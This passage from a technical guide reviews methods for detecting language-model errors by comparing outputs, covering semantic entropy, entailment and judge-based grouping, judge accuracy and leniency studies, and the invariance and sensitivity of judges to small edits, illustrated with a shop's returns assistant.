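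The best-known use of this method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced the idea in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave it its standard form in a *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might answer differently if asked again. The method has five steps:

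1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing group, testing entailment in both directions. If both hold, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
4. Estimate the probability of each group. The full version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. The discrete version, which needs only the texts, uses the share of answers in the group.
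5. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

If *p*_c is the probability of group *c*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c

Suppose that the shop's assistant answers the returns question five times.

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery" | A |
| "You have 30 days from delivery to return it" | A |
| "Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase" | B |
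| "You can send it back up to 30 days after it arrives" | A |
| "Returns are accepted within 14 days of delivery" | C |

The groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and ln 5, or about 1.61, if they all differed. Grouping mistakes change the result considerably. Wrongly putting the purchase answer in group A would lower the entropy to 0.50, and wrongly putting the fourth answer in its own group would raise it to 1.33. With only two outputs, the entropy is 0 if they match and 0.69 if they don't, so it adds nothing to a yes-or-no judgment of whether they match.

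Farquhar and colleagues tested entailment by giving GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asking whether the first answer entailed the second. The question matters because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about the capital of France. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer.

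These figures measure how well variation in meaning predicts errors, not how accurately the method groups answers. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a doubtful grouping. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the exact day probably didn't matter to the person asking.

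### How well entailment groups answers

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues tested the grouping step directly in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with several possible correct answers, like "Name a continent on Earth". A person removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving 131, and GPT-4o-mini answered each one 100 times. One person then sorted the responses by meaning. The table gives the share of response pairs on which each method agreed with that person about whether the two responses meant the same thing.

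| Method | Responses had several meanings | Responses all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, small trained classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

With a well-chosen cutoff, embeddings did nearly as well as entailment, and slightly better on one of the other measures for questions with several meanings. With a poor cutoff, they did much worse. Entailment needs no cutoff, which makes it more practical for someone without labelled data. However, the responses were only a few words or a sentence long, and another person might have sorted them differently.

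McCabe and colleagues also found that ten samples are usually too few to estimate semantic entropy accurately, because some meanings don't appear among them. A formula that ecologists use to account for unseen species estimates the total number of meanings as *kn* / (*n* − *f*), where *k* is the number of groups, *n* the number of answers and *f* the number of groups with one member. For the five answers about returns, it gives 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5, which suggests that the assistant would express two more meanings if asked often enough.

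A more accurate comparison does not always improve error detection. Chejarla replaced normalised exact match with two-way entailment on two sets of short factual questions. AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell by 0.011 to 0.026 for every method that relied on agreement between answers. Chejarla then read 200 of the 9,812 pairs of answers that entailment treated as equivalent but exact match did not. Of these matches, 175 were acceptable, nine were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong matches paired different short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi".

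Most of the merges therefore corrected a mistake that exact match had made, yet detection still got worse. Wrong merges may hurt detection more than correct ones help it, since they can make a wrong answer look confirmed, but Chejarla didn't test this. The entailment model was also small, and a larger one might have avoided many of the wrong merges. Adding samples from a second model family to the comparison had a clearer benefit, raising semantic entropy's AUROC by 1.7 to 4.0 points across all six tasks.

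Hoche and colleagues found the opposite error when they paired short correct answers, such as "It is Paris", with full sentences that gave the same fact. Entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29. These models can therefore treat different short names as the same answer, but they can also treat longer sentences that agree as different answers. The shop's answers are sentences, so spurious escalations may be its more common problem.

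### Same meaning or same fact

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison should test factual equivalence, or whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. They trained an embedding model to do this, using a language model's repeated answers to factual questions, which a judge marked as correct or incorrect. Training moved the embeddings of correct answers to the same question closer together and pushed those of correct and incorrect answers apart. The model receives the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

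Using it in place of the usual comparison improved error detection in 120 of 126 settings. The best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. It also needs less computation than entailment for large sets, because it processes each answer once rather than each pair. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, which is reasonable for a question about a capital city but not for "Name a continent on Earth", which has several different correct answers.

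Factual equivalence is also narrower than the shop's criterion. If a customer asks whether returns are free, "Returns are free" and "Returns are free, but we keep the delivery fee" may count as the same fact, although the customer learns about the fee only from the second. The entailment prompt in *VISTA* (2026) carries a similar risk because it instructs the model to ignore differences in detail and consider only whether one answer's core claim covers the other's.

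### Asking a judge directly

A direct question lets the shop give the judge its whole criterion, including the penny rule and the UNCLEAR verdict. An entailment test checks only whether one text follows from another, so it can't treat 40p as important in one setting and trivial in another. A direct question also needs only one call per pair, while two-way entailment needs up to two. Comparing every pair takes many more calls as the number of outputs grows, since five outputs make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

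The judge can err in either direction. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which judges grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy, and most errors involved separating wordy refusals that meant the same thing. Judges do worse on other tasks. On the 500 maths answers where the rule-based checker made 52 errors, a language-model judge made 249, including 168 wrong acceptances. The section "How accurate judges are on short answers" examines the reasons for these differences.

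### Comparing claim by claim

Long outputs contain many claims, and a single verdict on the whole output can hide a difference in one of them. Claim-by-claim comparison splits each output into short statements, matches those that correspond and compares each pair. Suppose one answer is "Returns are free, but we keep the delivery fee" and the other is "Returns are free". The claim about the fee has no counterpart in the second answer, so the omission is easy to find.

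*ListQA* (2026) applies this to lists. A program finds the one-to-one pairing of items with the most word overlap, and a judge marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Unpaired items count as incorrect. The judge is needed because word overlap alone would give credit to an item that matches the reference except for the year.

Farquhar and colleagues used a different version for biographies that GPT-4 had written. They extracted 150 factual claims about 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They used questions because generating each sentence again doesn't work well, since one attempt may cover the person's family and the next their profession.

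Testing every pair of *n* claims in both directions takes *n*(*n* − 1) checks, which grows quickly as *n* increases. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reduces this by using embeddings to find the *N* most similar claims to each one and testing entailment only among those, which takes at most 2*Nn* checks. For 20 claims and *N* = 5, that is at most 200 checks instead of 380. Embeddings are better for selecting pairs to test than for deciding whether two claims match, because a claim and its reversal usually have similar embeddings, so the pair still reaches the entailment test.

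Splitting text into claims can also lose information. The order in "Email us, then post the parcel" disappears unless the claims record it, and a condition such as "if it is unworn" can drop out too. The shop would need to tell the model that extracts the claims to keep conditions and order.

### Calling a judge only when a mechanical check finds no match

Many systems save money by combining methods. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first compare a model's answer to a search question with a list of accepted answers. If none matches exactly, a judge decides whether the answer means the same as one on the list. *Diagram-MMU* (2026) accepts the verdict of a rule-based check if its confidence score is 0.85 or above, and otherwise uses a judge. In a sample of 200 items, people agreed with 99.2% of the rule-based verdicts and 94.3% of the judge's.

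If the judge reviews only the pairs that a mechanical check marks as mismatches, it can correct false mismatches but not false matches. For example, if 200 of 1,000 pairs differ in substance and the mechanical check wrongly matches ten of them, those ten would be missed escalations even with a perfect judge.

The first check should therefore almost never produce a false match, even if it finds few matches, so strict exact match is suitable. The embedding check that Frias audited would be a poor choice, since it would have approved all 56 changed instructions without calling the judge. Loose normalisation has the same risk to a lesser degree. The shop could ignore capitals and spacing but keep units, numbers and negations, and have a person check a random sample of the matches to estimate how many are false.

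### Measuring disagreement without a judge

A second model can also signal a possible error without giving a verdict or writing an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and record the probability it gives to each token. If *p*_t is its probability for token *t*, given the question and the tokens before it, then an answer of *T* tokens has a cross-model perplexity of

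CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*_t)

A higher perplexity means that the second model gave the answer's tokens lower probabilities on average. If the model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.05, the perplexity rises to 2.29. In the paper's example, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives that year a low probability.

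The next table compares this measure with two alternatives on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), trivia without a source text (TriviaQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The figures are average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 | The second model reads the answer once |
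| String comparison with a second model's answer | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 | The second model writes its own answer |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 | The first model writes ten answers, and an entailment model groups them |

Perplexity takes little compute and is a reasonable filter for the exam questions, but it is a weak one for maths, where comparing final answers works far better. It also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

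For the shop, its main drawback is that it measures surprise at one output and does not compare two. A second model without the returns policy in its prompt has no basis for assigning "purchase" a lower probability than "delivery". With the policy it probably would, but it might also assign a low probability to an unusual wording of the correct rule, which would cause spurious escalations. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this sensitivity to paraphrase and suggest a measure that is less affected by wording, which averages the second model's uncertainty at each position regardless of which token the first model chose. Perplexity also fails when the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance.

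## How accurate judges are on short answers

A judge's easiest task is deciding whether a short answer agrees with a reference, since there is little to read and the verdict usually depends on one fact. In the best conditions, current models get about 96% or 97% of these verdicts right, but in other tests, judges reject 15% to 20% of correct answers.

The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose the shop uses a judge to check its assistant's answers against its returns policy, and escalates every answer that doesn't match. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the shop misses a case it should have escalated, and if the judge rejects a correct answer, the shop escalates a case unnecessarily.

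### Sixty judge designs on 600 exam answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 judge designs. They used 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, excluding multiple-choice questions and any that needed an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question once. The judges saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer, and replied "true" or "false". They therefore didn't have to solve the problems themselves, which is harder (see "Differences that comparing outputs does not reveal").

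The 60 designs combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it replies). The shortest prompt only stated the task. The middle one added instructions and four examples, and the longest added detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

Average accuracy was 96.5%, and individual designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Accuracy was almost the same at the default reasoning effort (96.5%) and at low effort (96.4%).

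### How consensus labels affect the accuracy figure

These figures partly measure how often the judges agreed with each other, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the designs gave it. This rule decided 553 of the 600 items, including 429 on which all 60 designs agreed. They labelled the other 47, which they call ambiguous, by hand.

All 60 designs score 100% by definition on the 429 unanimous items, even if their shared answer is wrong. Average accuracy on the next 124 items cannot fall below 90%. The labelling rule alone therefore guarantees an overall average of at least (429 + 0.9 × 124) / 600, or 90.1%.

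Judges averaged only 64.4% accuracy on the 47 hand-labelled items. These items make up 8% of the set but account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. One model's error counts imply that at least 31 of the 47 answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected all 47 would have scored at least 66%.

The 64.4% is too low as a general estimate because it comes from the items on which the judges disagreed. The 96.5% is probably too high, by an amount that depends on how often all the judges make the same mistake. If they were all wrong on 12 of the unanimous items, the true average would be 94.5%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that the consensus labels weaken their findings on accuracy.

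### Leniency

Leniency is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. It averaged 68.0% in the Stuttgart study but varied widely between models. Each row of the table covers 3,600 verdicts (six designs on 600 answers). The last two columns are calculated from the published error totals and leniency.

| Judge model | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, ambiguous items | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
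|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 33.7% | 97.2% | 208 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 62.3% | 86.8% | 105 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 59.8% | 78.9% | 105 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 68.8% | 77.2% | 71 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 63.5% | 69.4% | 75 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1% | 70.2% | 62.9% | 66 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 67.4% | 58.6% | 78 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 72.5% | 44.2% | 57 | 72 |
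| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 81.4% | 43.2% | 32 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 64.3% | 41.1% | 65 | 93 |

The models in the first and last rows differ by 56.1 points in leniency but only 1.5 points in accuracy. If the shop used Gemini 3.7 Flash, nearly all of the judge's errors would be missed escalations, whereas with GPT-5.6 Terra more than half would be unnecessary escalations. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because a model from the same company wrote them, but the study did not test this by having it judge answers from other companies' models.

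The consensus labels also affect how lenient a judge appears. On the 124 items where nearly all designs agreed, GPT-5.6 Terra made 57 errors, all rejections. Some of those rejections may have caught real mistakes in Gemini's answers that the other judges missed.

Longer prompts made judges stricter. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, mostly because the judges rejected more correct answers. In 12,000 verdicts per prompt, wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226, while wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 249. Accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.0%.

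One cause may be that the longest prompt also changed the criterion. It told judges to check the reasoning behind an answer and to reject the whole response if they found a critical error, even if the final answer looked right. The correct label for each item was the same under all three prompts, so a judge that followed this instruction could be marked wrong. The shop cares only about what the customer reads, so it should leave out such an instruction.

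The effect also depended on the model. Between the shortest and longest prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.7%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 93.7% to 94.7%.

Two judge designs that differed only in their model disagreed on an average of 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous items, compared with 4.1% of all 600 items. Changing only the prompt altered 17.5% of verdicts on the ambiguous items, and changing only the reasoning effort altered 13.5%. The choice of judge therefore matters mainly for the few answers that are hard to classify.

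### Results with human labels

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checked five judges against people on 150 answers to questions about long documents. The correct answers averaged 5.3 tokens. The judges' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 97.3%, a difference of two answers. The cheapest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 96.0% and cost about one seventy-fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 96.6%. An older method, which extracts the final answer from the response and then applies different rules to numbers, text and lists, scored 80.0% on the same answers.

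The result was worse for legal questions. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, used GPT-4o to grade answers about South Korean fire-safety regulations against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also rated the answers, with a kappa of 0.88 between them. The judge agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People had marked 72% of the answers correct, so the judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones.

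Agreement was lower still in the grouping test from *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, which scored how many of five responses shared a meaning. Two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, served as judges. Their scores matched the experts' exactly in 66% of cases, as mentioned earlier, and were within one for 91% of the 100 lists.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. The grouping score depends on comparing one response with four others. If a judge gets each comparison right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. So 66% exact agreement is consistent with about 90% accuracy on single pairs.

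Leniency also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. A judge that accepts 3% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of correct ones has a leniency of 80% when 80% of the answers are wrong, but 20% when 20% are wrong. GPT-4o's leniency on the legal questions was only about 8% (0.9 out of 11.7), but this can't be compared directly with the Stuttgart figures. The shop needs the two error rates separately for its planning.

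A second test on the *DocScope* benchmark suggests that longer texts are harder to judge. In this test, the judges decided whether a model's full response, with its page citations, supported a given fact. GPT-5.5 was 90.7% accurate, down from 96.7% on short answers, and Qwen3.6-Plus was 95.4% accurate, down from 97.3%. Agreement among the human annotators also fell, from 97.3% to 91.8%, so some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from cases without a clear answer.

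The legal answers have both difficulties, since they run to several sentences and whether one is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-4o was prompted to judge whether each answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so it had to decide how much detail was enough.

Answer length can't explain why the judge described earlier made 249 errors on 500 maths answers, because most final answers in maths are short. A weak model or an unsuitable prompt is a more likely cause, since all ten models in the Stuttgart study did well on technical questions.

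### Answers with too little or too much detail

Judges often disagree with people about answers that are correct but less detailed than the reference. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o could reject an answer as underspecified when a person would have accepted it. It also accepted generic answers that people marked wrong for omitting a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

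GPT-4o also rejected answers that gave more detail than a brief official reply. The judge had only that reply to compare with, so it could not confirm the extra detail. If the shop's reference said "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery", a similar judge might reject "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery, and you can post them or bring them to a branch", even if the shop does accept returns at its branches. A fuller reference would help. Telling the judge to ignore all extra detail would be risky, because the assistant might have invented it.

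The *DocScope* prompt allows extra explanation that doesn't contradict the reference, but rejects an answer that adds a false statement. The judge sees only the question and the two answers and must not use outside knowledge, so it can catch a false addition only if the reference contradicts it.

### Units, rounding and refusals

Prompts usually tell judges to accept the same quantity in another format, but these rules can be too loose or leave gaps. The *DocScope* prompt lists commas and currency symbols among the "minor formatting differences" to ignore. This works for "£45" and "45" when the question already names the currency, but a judge that followed the rule literally would also match "£45" with "€45", which are different amounts.

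The same prompt tells the judge to reject an answer if its main number differs from the reference, but it doesn't mention rounding, so the judge has to decide whether "about £45" matches "£44.60". The shop's penny rule settles that case. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a judge follows any one of these instructions, because a test set may contain only a few cases that test each one.

Refusals are hard to group because a model can decline in many ways, and they accounted for most of the errors in the grouping audits mentioned earlier. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* avoids this problem in its experiments by removing refusals before a judge groups the remaining answers.

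The shop can't discard refusals, because a refusal leaves the customer without an answer. It could first check whether each output answers the question. If neither does, the judge should still check what each one tells the customer to do next. "I don't know" and "I can't confirm that, so please email us before posting the parcel" are both refusals, but only the second gives the customer an instruction.

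### Correct answers missing from the reference

Even a judge that compares answers with the reference perfectly can give the wrong verdict if the reference is incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often this happens in EVOUNA, a public collection of answers to factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Two people labelled 400 answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the lists. From these labels, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks wrong are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong.

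They also checked the lists of accepted answers for 52 questions from other datasets. They found that 11 lists were partly wrong, and they could not decide whether another three were correct. One question asked where a river begins and ends, but the reference answer gave only where it ends.

Judges that rely on such lists reject correct answers that the lists omit. Feng, Zhang and Chen tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a judge with three prompts, giving it only the question, the answer and the list. When the prompt asked only for a verdict of correct or incorrect, the model rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. These rates are close to GPT-4o's on the legal questions, although the cause is partly different.

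These rates leave out answers that the judge declined to score. DeepSeek declined about 0.5%, but GPT-6.1 Terra declined 8% to 13% under the same three prompts. In tests of earlier prompts with DeepSeek, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. If the shop escalates every UNCLEAR verdict, many of the escalated answers may therefore be correct.

Feng, Zhang and Chen propose a method called FactForm, which looks for evidence beyond the list:

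1. A model writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone and summarises what it finds in a short note. It never sees the answer, so the answer can't influence the search.
2. The judge fills in a form, starting with whether the output gives an answer and whether that answer matches the list.
3. If there is no match, the judge checks whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. It uses its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the list and the note doesn't settle the matter.
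4. A program converts the form into a score. The judge's own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct counts for 10%.

On average, FactForm scored correct answers 0.082 below full marks, compared with 0.198 for the simple verdict. However, it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 for the simple verdict, and cost about four times as much per answer. FactForm's advantage came from answers that the lists had wrongly rejected. The simple verdict was more accurate on answers that EVOUNA marks correct. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's overall error was no lower than that of the simpler prompts.

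The shop has an advantage over a trivia dataset because the shop's own policy defines the correct answer. Its main risk is an outdated reference. If the shop extended its return period from 30 to 45 days without updating the judge's reference text, the judge would mark 45 days wrong and 30 days right. Keeping the reference current would take less work than adding a search.

### How one-sided errors distort later decisions

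Incomplete reference answers mostly cause judges to reject correct answers, and a larger sample does not cancel out these errors. The errors can also affect how a system decides when to withhold an answer. Suppose a model states the probability that its answer is correct, and developers consider a formula that adjusts these probabilities. They might choose the stated or adjusted probabilities, whichever have the lower Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

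In an example from Feng, Zhang and Chen, the model assigned a probability of 1.00 to a correct answer, and the adjusted figure was 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong because its wording was not on the list of accepted answers.

| Label | Model's own probability (1.00) | Adjusted probability (0.72) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (the truth) | 0 | 0.078 | Model's own |
| Wrong (exact match) | 1 | 0.518 | Adjusted |

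In the pilot study, exact match rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Since every error marked a correct answer wrong, the errors always favoured the less confident method. On 141 answers, the methods chosen with exact-match labels appeared to improve the Brier score by 0.239 but worsened it by 0.103 under human labels. A system that gave only answers with a probability of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

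The effect was much smaller on new questions, at 0.017, and could be due to chance. Judges also did better than exact match in the pilot, where each led to the same overall choice as the human labels. But on the new questions, judges that saw only the reference lists still favoured an adjusted probability, while the human labels slightly favoured the model's own probability.

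## How judges respond to small changes in longer text

A judge that grades short answers well may still overlook one changed condition in a paragraph. Measuring its accuracy won't reveal this unless the test set contains such cases, so researchers create them. They make one small edit to a text, knowing how it should affect the verdict, and check whether the judge's new verdict matches the correct one.

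Suppose the shop's assistant writes "You can return shoes within 30 days of delivery if they are unworn". Turning the sentence into a bulleted list is a superficial edit and should not change the verdict, but deleting "if they are unworn" is substantive and should change it.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers. If J(*x*) is the verdict on a text *x*, and T(*x*) is the edited text, then

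S = Pr[J(*x*) = J(T(*x*))] for superficial edits T

R = Pr[J(*x*) ≠ J(T(*x*))] for substantive edits T

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. A judge that keeps its verdict on 19 of 20 superficial edits and changes it on 8 of 20 substantive ones has an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.40.

These definitions of S and R assume that the judge scores each version separately. In direct comparison, the judge sees both versions together, so S is instead the share of superficial edits it calls "same", and R is the share of substantive edits it calls "different". A low S means unnecessary escalations, and a low R means missed ones. "Choosing when to escalate" gives the number of each.

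S and R have to be read together, because a judge can score perfectly on either one while ignoring the kind of edit. A judge that never changes its verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that always changes it has an S of 0 and an R of 1. The two scores add up to 1 for any judge that ignores the kind of edit. For example, a judge that changes its verdict at random on 30% of all edits has an S of 0.70 and an R of 0.30. A judge therefore responds to substance only to the extent that the sum exceeds 1.

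Chen and colleagues also prove that neither number limits the other, so evidence that a judge ignores length and formatting gives no information about whether it notices a dropped condition. They predict that remedies that make verdicts more stable, such as asking a judge several times and taking the majority, will raise S without raising R, but they have not tested this.

### Comparing judges at the same S

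With most judges, one number can be improved by letting the other get worse. Suppose two judges rate how much two answers differ, from 0 to 10, and the shop escalates any pair rated at or above a cut-off. The figures below are invented.

| Cut-off | Judge A: S | Judge A: R | Judge B: S | Judge B: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

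Judge A is better than Judge B at any given S. When both have an S of 0.90, Judge A detects 70% of the substantive edits and Judge B detects 35%. But if the shop ran Judge A with a cut-off of 6 and Judge B with a cut-off of 2, Judge B would look more sensitive (0.80 against 0.45).

Each judge's pairs of S and R form a trade-off curve, and judges can be compared fairly by their R at the same S. Commercial models usually lack an adjustable cut-off, so Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score and applied the cut-offs themselves.

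### Seven judges on scientific sentences

Each judge graded single sentences on whether they claimed more than the evidence supported. One model wrote the edits to the sentences, a model from a second family checked them, and people decided whether each edit changed the claim. After this human review, 246 substantive and 96 superficial edits remained. The judges came from other model families, so no family assessed its own work.

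The table gives the results at a cut-off where each judge's S was at least 0.90. Scope edits make a claim cover more situations, and strength edits state the claim more firmly.

| Judge | S | R, all substantive edits | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
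| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict on 31.9% of substantive edits and 5.5% of superficial ones, so they responded to substance but missed about two-thirds of the substantive edits. Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%.

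S is high partly because the researchers chose cut-offs that guaranteed at least 0.90. The judges' S values were also only approximately matched. Llama 4 Scout's S was 0.979 and Claude Haiku's was 0.917, so some of the gap in R between them may come from a stricter cut-off. GLM-4.7-Flash used most grades so rarely that it had only two usable cut-offs. The fairest comparison is between Nemotron and DeepSeek, which had the same S. Nemotron detected 44.7% of the substantive edits and DeepSeek 24.5%.

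### Which edits the judges missed

| Edit | Kind | Items | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format shift | Superficial | 20 | 0.029 |
| Register shift | Superficial | 54 | 0.053 |
| Reordering | Superficial | 22 | 0.084 |
| Removed hedge | Strength | 48 | 0.210 |
| Added intensifier | Strength | 49 | 0.235 |
| Wider population | Scope | 34 | 0.299 |
| Tense or modality shift | Scope | 26 | 0.358 |
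| Removed condition | Strength | 33 | 0.379 |
| Domain extension | Scope | 25 | 0.445 |
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 31 | 0.445 |

The judges detected a change from "some" to "all" more than twice as often as a deleted "may". For the shop, this suggests that a judge is most likely to miss changes like "Refunds usually take five days" becoming "Refunds take five days".

The gap between scope and strength edits averaged 0.121 and had the same sign for all seven judges, though it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Resampling the sentences gave a range of 0.052 to 0.189, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Length is unlikely to explain it either. Scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and strength edits to shorten them, but the judges graded longer sentences slightly higher, which would have made scope edits harder to catch.

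However, the judges noticed removed conditions, which counts as a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues found afterwards that they could explain the results slightly better by separating edits to explicit statements of coverage from edits to words of certainty and degree. The rates for individual edits are therefore a better guide than the two averages.

An incidental result of the study suggests why models miss these edits. The model that checked the edits was given both sentences and asked, among other things, whether the edited version had a broader scope. It reported a change in 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. In one check of an earlier version of the procedure, it rejected all 12 strength edits, each time noting the change but calling it unimportant. A model can detect a difference and still dismiss it as superficial.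 This is why the shop's criterion lists "how firmly the shop commits itself", although no one has tested whether such an instruction raises R.

### How far these results apply

The comparison with people favors the annotators, who saw the two sentences side by side, while each judge graded one sentence at a time. A judge may also have detected a change that was too small to alter its grade. Separate scoring probably explains some of the missed edits, but it can't explain all of them, because the checking model was given both sentences and still missed most edits. However, people had not confirmed all the edits in that larger set, and a question about "scope" is a poor way to ask about hedges.

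The study also covers only one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. It was meant to cover four domains, but the published tables pool them. None of the edits changed a number or reversed a claim, and such changes should be easier to notice than a missing hedge. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, well below the strongest available in late 2026, so the average R of 0.319 is weak evidence of what the best current judge would achieve.

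S could also be too high, because it leaves out padding and elaboration, and changes in length may affect a judge more than changes in format.

### Validation sets that reward surface form

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary validation often can't show that a judge misses many substantive edits, because the judge can agree with many of the labels without reading for substance.

They tested this on public datasets for validating judges. Most consist of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. They trained three simple programs to predict the labels. One used only length, another used counts of features such as punctuation marks, digits and hedging words, and the third used short strings of characters. None of the programs saw the question or any evidence. Guessing would match 50% of the labels.

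| Validation set | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

The paper gives the range of 55% to 67% for five sets, but it comes from only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses. "Surface form" is also a slight overstatement, since strings of three to five characters can capture some of the content.

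The labels could still be right, since people may prefer longer responses because they are more helpful. But these results change how to interpret an agreement figure. A judge that matched 70% of the MT-Bench votes would be 20 points above guessing but less than 3 points above a program that doesn't use the question.

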